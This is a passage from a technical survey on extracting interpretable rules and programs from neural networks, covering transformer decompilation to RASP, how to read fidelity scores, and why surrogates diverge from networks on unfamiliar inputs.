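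RASP, a small programming language from 2021, has operations that mirror these steps. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate ordinary trained transformers into a dialect they call D-RASP. Its programs start with two variables, the token at each position and the position's number, and have four main operations:

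- **Select** scores pairs of positions. The score of position s for position i is q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q and k are variables and A is a table of numbers.
- **Aggregate** turns the scores into weights with a softmax, as attention does, and averages a variable using those weights.
- **Element-wise operations** apply a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- **Project** turns a variable into a score for each possible output token.

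The translation works by multiplying out the transformer's own formulas. In the first layer, the vector at a position is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are learned matrices. With Q and K as the head's query and key matrices, its attention score is

(E·token + P·pos)ᵀ QᵀK (E·token + P·pos).

This expands into four terms, one of which is tokenᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token. The bracketed matrix has one row and one column for each token in the alphabet, and its entries show how strongly one token attends to another. This table is readable, unlike the original weights, because it no longer contains the unnamed internal dimensions. The other three terms give similar tables for positions and for tokens paired with positions. Later layers expand in the same way, with one variable for each path information can take through the network.

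Layer normalization complicates this expansion. Before a vector enters an attention head or MLP, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the result doesn't split into separate contributions. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing the divisor with a constant doesn't noticeably change the outputs. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the transformer. MLPs don't need this assumption, since the program can include each one whole, as an unexplained function.

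The exact program is usually far too long to read. Its size for a model with four layers and four heads per layer follows from Huang and colleagues' counting rule, which also splits every MLP into single-input pieces:

- The program starts with 2 variables, and each layer multiplies the number by ten. The four heads add four new copies of every variable, and the MLP then doubles the total. After three layers there are 2,000 variables.
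- In the fourth layer, each head needs a select line for every pair of variables. That makes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million lines.
- The remaining lines bring the total to 16,201,616.

### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by causal pruning, which cuts connections and measures the effect on the output. They attach a trainable gate to every connection and learn a constant to stand in for whatever a closed gate blocks. Training minimises

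(difference from the original model's outputs) + λ × (number of connections kept).

A larger λ gives a shorter and usually less faithful program, so they try many values. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune whole components, then paths through the surviving components, and finally individual select terms. The same training also fits the constants that replace the divisors in layer normalization.

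The last step tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives from a library. One primitive table selects positions that hold the same token, another selects the previous position, and a primitive function keeps only the largest entry of a vector. The method accepts a primitive only if the program still matches the model closely enough. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLPs. For the rest, a person has to interpret a heat map of the table or examples of the function's inputs and outputs.

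The pruned program for finding the most frequent character in a string has three lines:

1. **Aggregate** the tokens with equal weights, which gives each character's share of the string.
2. **Project** the shares onto the output, so that each character's score depends on its share.
3. **Apply a softmax** to turn the scores into a prediction.

For "babcb", ignoring the special markers around the string, the shares are 0.6 for b and 0.2 each for a and c, so the program outputs b. Pruning produced equivalent three-line programs from two different models, a single-layer model whose translation had 56 lines and the four-layer model, whose translation had 16,201,616. The program explains why these models handle long strings, since shares mean the same thing at any length.

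The program for copying a string without repeated tokens uses two select-and-aggregate steps. The first labels each position with the token before it. The second finds the position whose label matches the current token and outputs the token there. Earlier research had found this pattern, called an "induction head", in language models.

The program for parentheses nested up to four deep resembles what L* extracted from recurrent networks, but it tracks depth by shares of tokens instead of a state for each level. It computes the shares of opening parentheses, closing parentheses and the marker that starts the string. The marker occurs once, so its share is 1/n in a string of n tokens, and the program uses this share as a unit for counting. It allows another opening parenthesis while the shares of opening and closing parentheses differ by less than four times the marker's share, and it allows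 the string to end when the two shares are equal.

### Which transformers decompile

Huang and colleagues trained small models, with up to four layers and 256 dimensions, on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. A model "length-generalizes" if it still does well on the longer inputs. Earlier theory had linked length generalization to the existence of a short RASP program for the task, so the team expected to decompile only the models that length-generalized.

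They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. A match requires the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so the criterion is stricter for longer answers. If errors were independent, a program would need to agree with the model at about 99.8% of positions for a 50-token answer, compared with 90% for a one-token answer.

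The table counts tasks, using the model that generalized best on each one.

| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Length-generalizing, decompiled | 8 | 9 |
| Length-generalizing, not decompiled | 0 | 5 |
| Not length-generalizing, decompiled | 0 | 0 |
| Not length-generalizing, not decompiled | 3 | 3 |

The algorithmic tasks fit the theory perfectly. The three failures were binary addition, copying strings with repeated tokens, and parity (whether the number of 1s is even).

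On the formal languages, decompilation failed for five models that generalized. All five classified every long test string correctly, but no constant could replace their layer normalization. One of the five languages is the set of strings without 000, which a four-state automaton can recognize. Another is parentheses nested up to three deep, although the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. Huang and colleagues point to a theoretical reason to expect failure for only one of the five languages.

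They argue that failing to decompile a model that doesn't generalize is a finding about the model, not a fault in the method. That may be right, but the method also failed on 5 of the 22 tasks where the model did generalize, so an auditor can't conclude from a failed decompilation that a model has no simple algorithm.

Whether a model decompiles also depends on the random seed. Huang and colleagues trained ten models on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the seed. All ten sorting models decompiled, but only one of the ten counting models did, and it was also the only one that generalized. However, on a task that interleaves three majority votes, two models decompiled although none of the ten generalized. When several models for the same task decompiled, their programs tended to be similar.

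They also checked whether erratic behaviour on long inputs was preventing decompilation. Six models were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and poor beyond that. When the program had to match the model only on the shorter inputs, three of the six decompiled. Those three programs no longer matched the models on longer inputs, so they couldn't be used to explain why the models failed there.

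The theorem about exact translation doesn't cover any of the short programs. Pruning, splitting the MLPs and substituting primitives are approximations, and so is using a constant in layer normalization, unless it changes nothing. The evidence for the final programs is their agreement with the model on sampled inputs, which averaged 95%.

### Larger models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are too varied. They think it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, and they cite induction heads as a sign of this, but they haven't tested the idea. Their method also assumes that a model encodes positions the way GPT-2 does, and most current models encode them differently.

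Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, approach larger models less directly. They test whether two networks solve a task the same way without identifying how either one solves it. If a large model matched a small one, researchers could interpret the small one instead.

Their test starts from a model's circuit, the subset of components responsible for its behaviour on the task. Changing components outside the circuit gives variants that should still work the same way. The test then checks whether each model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models work alike, both outcomes should be equally likely, and the score is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

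They first tried the test on transformers with known algorithms. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and generated 100 transformers from each. Models built from the same program scored high. Sorting models built from different programs averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting models.

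They then studied two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, including Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would be enough to interpret the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

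But someone would still have to interpret the smaller model, which is much larger than anything Huang and colleagues decompiled. The test also requires knowing the circuit in advance, and for this task Sun and Toneva took the circuits from earlier studies. A high score indicates that two models work alike on one task, so researchers can use it to extend an explanation of one model to the other, but they need another method to find that explanation.

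## What a fidelity score measures

Most of the extraction methods covered so far come with a fidelity score, usually a percentage. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, and a surrogate with a very high score can still be useless.

### Fidelity as a probability

Let f be the network, s the surrogate and D the distribution of inputs. Fidelity is then a probability:

F = P(s(x) = f(x)), with x drawn from D.

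Researchers estimate F by testing n inputs from D and dividing the number of agreements by n.

A surrogate's fidelity depends on D. The rule "approve homeowners" agrees with the lender's two-of-three network on every applicant when the homeowners are exactly the applicants with steady jobs, but on only 75% of applicants when all eight kinds are equally common. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the test inputs.

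Some related scores use the same formula with a narrower D. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes fidelity within one class and fidelity near a single input. It also describes fidelity for a single rule, which is how often the network gives the rule's answer on the inputs the rule covers.

Numerical outputs need another measure, because two models almost never produce the same number. A common choice is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between s and f to the variance of f. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the network's average output scores 0. Papers define "fidelity" differently. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), it is an average loss, so lower values are better. Scores also depend on the scale of the outputs. A difference of 1 in log-odds can separate 50% from 73%, or 99.3% from 99.8%, so a surrogate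 may look poor in log-odds and excellent in probabilities.

### When one answer dominates

Suppose a network screens for a rare disease and answers "no" for 95% of patients. A surrogate that always answers "no" has 95% fidelity, although it misses every patient the network flags.

Measuring agreement separately for each class exposes the problem, since this surrogate matches all of the network's "no" answers and none of its "yes" answers. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) reports fidelity this way, as true-positive and true-negative rates with the network's answers as the reference.

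Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in a single number:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. pₑ is the agreement expected if each model gave its answers as often as it does now, but independently of the other model. Suppose a second surrogate, tested on 1,000 patients, flags 30 of the 50 that the network flags, plus 20 others:

| | "Always no" | Second surrogate |
|---|---|---|
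| Fidelity | 95% | 96% |
| Agreement where the network answers "yes" | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement where the network answers "no" | 100% | 97.9% |
| κ | 0 | 0.58 |

The two have nearly the same plain fidelity, but their κ and per-class figures differ. The same thing happens with real data. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judge language models' reasoning. They agreed on 82.3% of cases of one type, with a κ of 0.35, and on 80.8% of another type, with a higher κ of 0.42.

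Kappa is hard to compare between tasks, however, because it falls when one answer dominates. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 90% of each class has a κ of 0.80 if the classes are equally common, but only 0.43 if the network answers "yes" 5% of the time. The drop reflects a real difference, since in the second case the network answers "no" for about two thirds of the inputs where the surrogate answers "yes".

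*Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares two models' labels for research papers, also reports Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that stays stable when labels are unbalanced. That stability is a drawback when judging surrogates, because a surrogate that always answers "no" would get an AC1 of about 0.95. Per-class agreement seems the safest figure to report, since it shows which answers the surrogate fails to reproduce.

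### What a test sample can rule out

A surrogate can match the network on every test input and still disagree with it on others. If the two disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent test inputs include no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is 0.1% and n is 3,000. A perfect score on 3,000 inputs therefore rules out only disagreement rates above about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a bank that scores a million applicants a year would have about 1,000 for whom the surrogate and the network disagree.

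The limit is roughly 3/n, so getting it down to 0.01% takes 30,000 inputs.

When a test finds disagreements, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(F(1 − F)/n). TREPAN's fidelity on the promoter task was 85.7% over 468 examples, which gives a margin of 3.2 percentage points. Per-class figures are less certain because they are calculated from fewer inputs. The 60% in the disease example comes from 50 patients, so its margin is about 14 points.

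These formulas assume independent inputs. If inputs come in groups of m, and disagreements within a group have correlation ρ, then n inputs count as only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, testing a policy on ten episodes of 100 steps each gives 1,000 states, but with a ρ of 0.1 they count as only about 92. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* applies this correction to a different score, the rate at which a language model found flaws that the researchers had planted. The language model audited 24 flawed models three times each, but the three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs counted as 24.

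The test inputs also have to be new. If researchers used them to fit the surrogate, or to pick the best of several, the score will tend to be too high.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The introduction gave rough counts of the promoter sequences on which only the network or only the tree was right. The exact shares follow from the accuracy and fidelity figures that Craven and Shavlik reported. Let N be the share of cases where only the network is right, and T the share where only the tree is right:

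- N + T = 100% − 85.7% = 14.3%, because with two classes exactly one model is right in each disagreement.
- N − T = 90.6% − 87.6% = 3.0%, the networks' accuracy minus the trees', because the cases where both are right cancel out.

So N is 8.65% and T is 5.65%. Both models are right on 81.95% of cases and both are wrong on the remaining 3.75%. The same calculation works for TREPAN's other tasks:

| Task | Fidelity | Only network right | Only tree right | Both wrong | Network errors that the tree repeats |
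|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 13.9% | 90% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 8.65% | 5.65% | 3.75% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 5.15% | 2.45% | 3.45% | 58% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 2.75% | 1.35% | 6.45% | 83% |

The last column matters most to someone who wants to explain a network's mistake. The protein-coding trees have nearly the same overall fidelity as the heart-disease trees, but they repeat far fewer of their networks' errors.

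Much of the agreement in such figures arises because both models are usually correct. If the promoter networks and trees made their errors independently, they would still agree on 0.906 × 0.876 + 0.094 × 0.124 = 80.5% of cases. The measured agreement is only about five percentage points higher.

Close agreement with a network also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate keeps what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to its outputs. The formula matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the scores were:

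- 0.87 for the network
- 0.78 for a linear formula trained directly on the data
- 0.67 for the linear surrogate

The surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the network's advantage over the ordinary linear formula was only 0.09. The small share a surrogate misses can therefore include most of what makes a network better than a simple model.

This doesn't explain why the surrogate did so much worse than the ordinary formula. If all the scores come from the same data, a least-squares surrogate can score at most 0.13 below that formula, which is the share of variation that the network fails to explain. The actual gap of 0.11 is close to this maximum, which would mean that nearly all of the network's error was linear, for example because the network exaggerated the effect of age throughout. Most well-trained networks probably don't have this fault, so the gap should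 usually be smaller.

Accuracy can also improve while fidelity falls. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, adding distances to the training labels cut the classification error of one group of neural-network copies by an average of 16.6%, while their disagreement with the original rose by 6.0%.

A faithful surrogate also reproduces any noise the network has learned. In the clinical audit, the language model reported 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws. Only 11% of them held in patients from a later period, compared with 6% for random pairs of variables.

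### Equal outputs and different reasons

Suppose a network approves a loan only if the applicant has both a home and a steady job. Among 1,000 applicants, 480 have both, 480 have neither, 20 have only a home and 20 have only a job. Two very small trees approximate the network:

- Tree A approves everyone who owns a home. It disagrees with the network on the 20 applicants who have only a home.
- Tree B approves everyone with a steady job. It disagrees on the 20 who have only a job.

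Trees A and B both have 98% fidelity, and their per-class agreement and κ are also identical. But for a refused applicant who doesn't own a home or have a job, tree A implies that buying a home would be enough for approval, while tree B implies that finding a job would be. The network would still refuse the applicant in both cases.

Changing one input at a time shows how the trees differ from the network. The network switches to refusal if an approved applicant loses either their job or their home. Of these two changes, tree A responds only to the loss of the home, and tree B only to the loss of the job.

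Some researchers call agreement in outputs "external fidelity" and agreement in the decision process "internal fidelity". *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) describes one way to assess internal fidelity, which is to rank the features by importance in each model and correlate the rankings. This is a fairly weak test, because a tree that approves homeowners and one that refuses them would have identical feature rankings. Bonasera and Carrizosa extract rules from forests of decision trees, so they can also make a more direct comparison by counting how many trees in the forest share a complete path, or at least one condition, with the extracted rules. The same comparison can't be made for a neural network, because it contains no such conditions.

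Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured the difference between these kinds of agreement in language models. They wanted to know when researchers can study an open model in place of a closed one, so the surrogates were other language models and not rules. They compared 11 models on several benchmarks, including BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. They distinguished three levels:

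- **Prediction fidelity** compares the log-odds that two models give to "yes" over "no".
- **Attribution fidelity** compares how much those log-odds change when the researchers delete a sentence from the prompt.
- **Mechanistic fidelity** compares internal quantities, such as which words each model attends to.

Each score is a squared correlation, so it ignores differences in scale. The table gives the median over pairs of models on BoolQ:

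| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all questions, the models agreed much more on answers than on which sentences mattered, but this gap mostly disappeared among questions with the same correct answer. As with the promoter trees, much of the agreement in predictions came from both models answering correctly. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because keeping only the questions that both models got right narrows the range of log-odds, which can by itself lower a correlation.

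Similar attention patterns were not good evidence that models answered for similar reasons. The open models' attention patterns agreed closely (median 0.904), but one model's attention had almost no relation to which deletions changed another model's answer (median 0.002).

This suggests that agreement between the outputs of extracted rules and those of the network can't by itself support a claim about what the network relies on. Someone making that claim should at least change the inputs the rules mention, one at a time, and check whether the network's output changes as the rules predict.

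### The trade-off between fidelity and size

A larger surrogate can usually match a network more closely, but the size needed rises steeply as fidelity approaches 100%. The network in the earlier example approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt. If both are spread evenly, even the best ordinary decision tree with n leaves disagrees with the network on 1/(2n) of inputs, so 95% fidelity takes 10 leaves, 99% takes 50, and 99.9% takes 500.

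A surrogate that can compare two features can match this network perfectly with only one test, "income > debt". The trade-off therefore depends on the form of the rules as well as on the network.

In the clinical audit, for example, the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and a mean R² of 0.976, while an analyst's had a median of 42 terms and a mean R² of 0.959. Tripling the length reduced the unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%, although the two kinds of surrogate also differed in which terms they used. The researchers concede that a clinician could not read the longer ones at a glance.

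Another option is to explain the network's behavior on only some of its inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted simple surrogates to the inputs within a chosen distance of one case, and found that fidelity generally rose as the distance shrank. The explanation can also change with the distance. In one of their examples, a feature had a positive effect in the surrogate for the widest region but a negative effect in the surrogates for smaller regions. A local surrogate that is right about one applicant may therefore be misleading about another.

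Because of this trade-off, readers can learn little about an extraction method from a single fidelity score. If papers reported fidelity at several rule-set sizes, for a stated set of inputs, readers could choose the size they can use.

### What sizes people can follow

Papers on extraction usually measure comprehensibility by counting rules, leaves or symbols. Experiments with people only partly support this.

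Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who met their criteria, mainly passing practice questions. Participants used short rule sets to answer questions about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so prior knowledge couldn't help them. Some participants saw rule sets that varied in length (2, 5 or 10 lines). For others, the number of concepts or the repetition of conditions varied instead. The main results were:

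- Each extra line added about one second to the response time.
- Each new concept added about six seconds. A concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules use, such as "steady job and no missed payment".
- People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions.
- None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

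The surprising finding about named concepts matters for weight-based methods that keep hidden units as intermediate steps, because the rules they produce are shorter but may not be quicker to use. The lack of an effect on accuracy offers limited reassurance, because participants were told to put accuracy before speed and could spend longer on harder rules.

In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer and made more mistakes when deciding whether changing one input would change the result than when working out the result itself. Refused applicants are asking the first kind of question when they want to know what to change.

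Total size may be the wrong measure of how easy a decision tree is to understand. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) analysed 69 people's answers to a survey of 98 questions. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf that a person had to reach to answer. A large tree can therefore be easy to use for a case that ends at a shallow leaf.

Other studies conflict. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes one with 100 students in which larger models were no harder to understand, and perhaps easier. It also cites a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a tree learner's rules as too short. A rule can be easy to understand without being convincing, and the experts may have objected because the rules left out symptoms they considered relevant.

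The best format seems to depend on the task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) summarises one study in which decision tables worked better than trees or lists, and another in which structured if-then-else text worked better than trees or tables for finding the conditions that matched a case.

Few experiments use rules extracted from an actual network. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people used an interactive display of 20 such rules, each with at most three conditions. They completed 12 tasks at an average of 74 seconds each, and one had trouble understanding that a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. ECLAIRE's rule set for the MAGIC data was about 20 times as long.

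## Why agreement breaks on unfamiliar inputs

Fidelity can fall when the inputs change, even if the network and the surrogate stay the same. An example with a single unit shows how far it can fall.

### One rule with three fidelity scores

Suppose c always equals a in the available data for the threshold unit whose weights earlier reduced to 2-of-{a, b, c}. When a is true, so is c, and the unit is on. When a is false, only b can be true, so the unit is off. The rule "on if a" therefore has 100% fidelity on any test set drawn from this data, however large.

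The last three columns of the table give the share of inputs with each combination, first in these data (with a and b each true half the time) and then in two other populations.

| a, b, c | Unit | Rule "a" | c equals a | All equally common | c is the opposite of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | on | on | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | on | on | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | on | on | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
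| 1, 0, 0 | **off** | **on** | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | **on** | **off** | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | off | off | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | off | off | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 0 | off | off | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Fidelity of rule "a" | | | 100% | 75% | 50% |

When c is the opposite of a, exactly one of the two is true, so the unit's output depends only on b. The rule then matches that output no more often than a coin toss would.

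The original data contain only four of the eight combinations. A surrogate can output anything on the other four without losing fidelity, so 2⁴ = 16 different functions score 100%, and only one of them is the function the unit computes. A method that prefers short rules will choose "a" or "c" over the longer, correct rule, because all three fit equally well. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026), which extracts formulas from networks that classify quantum experiments, warns that noise increases the number of equally predictive but qualitatively different models.

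### Two bounds on the damage

Let P be the distribution used to measure fidelity, Q the new distribution, and E the set of inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree. The disagreement rate is P(E) under the old distribution and Q(E) under the new one.

The first bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. E is one such set, so

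Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

The second applies if no input is more than C times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up the probabilities of the inputs in E gives

Q(E) ≤ C × P(E).

Suppose first-time buyers go from 2% of a lender's applicants to 6%, while the mix of applicants within that group and within the rest stays the same. The total variation distance is 0.04 and C is 3. If the surrogate disagreed with the network on 1% of the old applicants, the total variation bound on disagreement for the new ones is 5% and the bound using C is 3%. If it disagreed on 10%, the bounds are 14% and 30%. Both bounds always hold, so the lender can use the lower one.

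The first bound is useless when the distance is close to 1, that is, when the old and new inputs hardly overlap. The second is useless when C times the old disagreement reaches 100%, or when Q includes an input that was impossible under P, because then no finite C exists. For the unit, moving from "c equals a" to "all equally common" gives a distance of 0.5, so the first bound allows 50% disagreement, although the actual figure is 25%. Moving to "c is the opposite of a" gives a distance of 1, so the first bound rules out nothing. No finite C exists in either case. Without more information about the surrogate, the first bound can't be improved here, because one of the 16 functions matches the unit on every familiar input and contradicts it on all the others.

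Many small changes can also combine into a large one. Suppose a network has 100 independent yes/no inputs, and the chance of a "yes" rises from 50% to 60% for each. The total variation distance is then about 0.69, and C is about 83 million, because the input with 100 yeses becomes 1.2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The bounds are therefore useful mainly when familiar kinds of cases appear in somewhat different proportions. They are harder to apply to a surrogate that controls a car or a drone, because the surrogate's actions help determine Q.

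### Transformers on new brackets and new languages

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of failure in transformers. They trained small models, simplified part of each one, and checked how often the simplified version made the same prediction as the original. The simplified versions are still neural networks, not rules, but one of the simplifications is clustering, which researchers also use to extract automata from recurrent networks.

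The first task used strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings, then tested whether they could predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket. They used three kinds of test string:

- **Seen structures** have the same sequence of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but different bracket types. For example, "[()]" and "{[]}" have the same structure.
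- **Unseen structures** have a new sequence but stay within 10 levels.
- **Unseen depths** come from a language that allows up to 20 levels.

The original models were perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on unseen structures and about 75% accurate on unseen depths. Their first layer appears to compute each position's nesting depth. The second layer uses this depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

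An attention head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each candidate position. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

1. **Fewer dimensions.** They found the directions in which the keys and queries varied most, using 1,000 training strings, and discarded the rest.
2. **Clustering.** They grouped the same vectors and replaced each one with the centre of the nearest group.
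3. **One-hot attention.** They put all the attention on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several. This method needs no data.

A simplified model with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original network on structures seen in training. On unseen structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. Simplifying by clustering had the same problem. Someone who used either simplification to predict how the network would handle new strings would have underestimated its accuracy.

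The one-hot attention surrogate stayed faithful on unseen structures, but on unseen depths it was slightly more accurate than the original network. This is also a failure of fidelity, because someone relying on the surrogate would expect correct answers where the network makes mistakes. A surrogate can therefore pass one test on unfamiliar inputs and fail another.

Comparing the two models' mistakes suggests what the simplification removed. When the original model made an error at a shallow depth, it tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low, probably because its vectors strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even. A simplified version with eight dimensions made similar errors at shallow depths. Beyond 10 levels, its errors no longer resembled the original's, and it failed on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

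For the second task, predicting the next character of computer code, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then simplified the models by reducing the dimensions of one attention head at a time. They counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error by the simplified model. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it did not visibly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also helps predict the type of bracket, so precise attention matters less.

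The drop was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and keywords. In the worst case, simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. That head seems to be an induction head, the copying mechanism that also appeared in the decompiled transformer programs. An average over all characters would partly hide this drop, because many characters are easy to predict from local context.

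These gaps have two plausible explanations, which suggest different remedies. The 1,000 strings used for the simplification contained no unfamiliar cases, so including some might help. But even with such cases in the data, the method may discard a feature that matters for generalization if it accounts for little of the variation between vectors. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

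### Equations that generalize better than their networks

A surrogate can also stay accurate on inputs where the network fails. The best-known example uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. A typical program starts with simple formulas built from inputs, constants and operations such as addition and logarithms. It repeatedly alters and recombines the ones that fit best, and returns several formulas of different lengths.

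Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, choose between these formulas by how much the logarithm of the error falls per unit of added complexity. Suppose formulas of complexity 5, 7 and 12 have errors of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.04. The log error falls by 0.69 per unit from complexity 5 to 7, but by only 0.04 per unit from 7 to 12, so the method chooses the formula of complexity 7.

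The search becomes impractical when there are many inputs, so Cranmer and colleagues first train a graph network, which divides the problem into parts:

1. One small network takes a pair of objects and computes a "message", a list of numbers about how one affects the other.
2. The model adds up the messages that each object receives.
3. A second small network turns the sum into a prediction for that object.
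4. A penalty during training pushes most of the numbers in the messages towards zero, so that few remain to be explained.
5. Symbolic regression finds a separate formula for each small network.

If each of two functions could be any of a billion formulas, searching for both together would mean considering 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately would mean considering only two billion formulas. On simulated particles, the method often, but not always, recovered the force law used in the simulation, including spring and inverse-square laws.

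Cranmer and colleagues then applied it to a problem with no known formula. Their data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The network had to predict each halo's overdensity, meaning how far the density of matter there exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. Only one number in the messages carried useful information, and the extracted formula was

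overdensity of halo i = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between halos i and j, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The formula gives the most weight to nearby massive halos. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists designed by hand.

To test generalization, they removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula again. It had the same form as before. They fitted its constants to the same reduced data and compared average errors:

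| | Halos like those in training | Removed halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted equation | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

On unfamiliar halos, the network's error more than doubled, while the equation's rose by a tenth. This made the network less accurate than the equation, although it had been more accurate on familiar halos.

These errors compare each model with the simulation rather than with the other model, so they don't measure fidelity. But the equation's predictions must differ from the network's, on average, by at least the difference between their average errors. That minimum is 0.142 − 0.0892 = 0.053 on the removed halos and 0.018 on familiar ones.

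A simpler case shows how an equation can match the true law but not the network. Suppose the true law is y = x², and a network has learned it accurately for x between 0 and 1. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they continue in a straight line far from the training data. If this one continues from x = 1 with the law's slope at that point, which is 2, it follows y = 2x − 1 and outputs 5 at x = 3. The equation y = x² gives 9, which is correct for the law but 4 more than the network's output. A physicist would keep the equation and discard the network, but an auditor who has to predict the network's behaviour at x = 3 needs a surrogate that outputs 5.

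Cranmer and colleagues wanted to find the underlying law, so they fitted the equation's constants to the simulation instead of the network's outputs. That makes sense if the equation is meant to replace the network, but it gives up some fidelity to the network in exchange for accuracy.

### Later tests of extracted equations

Later results are mixed. In *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023), Shao, de Santi and colleagues trained a graph network to infer the universe's matter content from halo positions and speeds. The extracted equations had an average error of 6.7%, close to the network's 6.4%, and both the equations and the network remained accurate on simulations from several other programs.

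Galaxies were a harder test because neither the network nor the equations had used any in training, and the network failed on them. The equations were also inaccurate until the researchers retuned one constant for each group of simulations, after which the average errors ranged from about 4% to 16%. This shows a practical advantage of a short equation, since someone can find the one constant that needs to change. It doesn't show that the equations extrapolate better, because the network received no such adjustment. Shao and colleagues had also improved the accuracy of two equations by editing them by hand to respect a physical symmetry, but those edits came from physics, not from the network.

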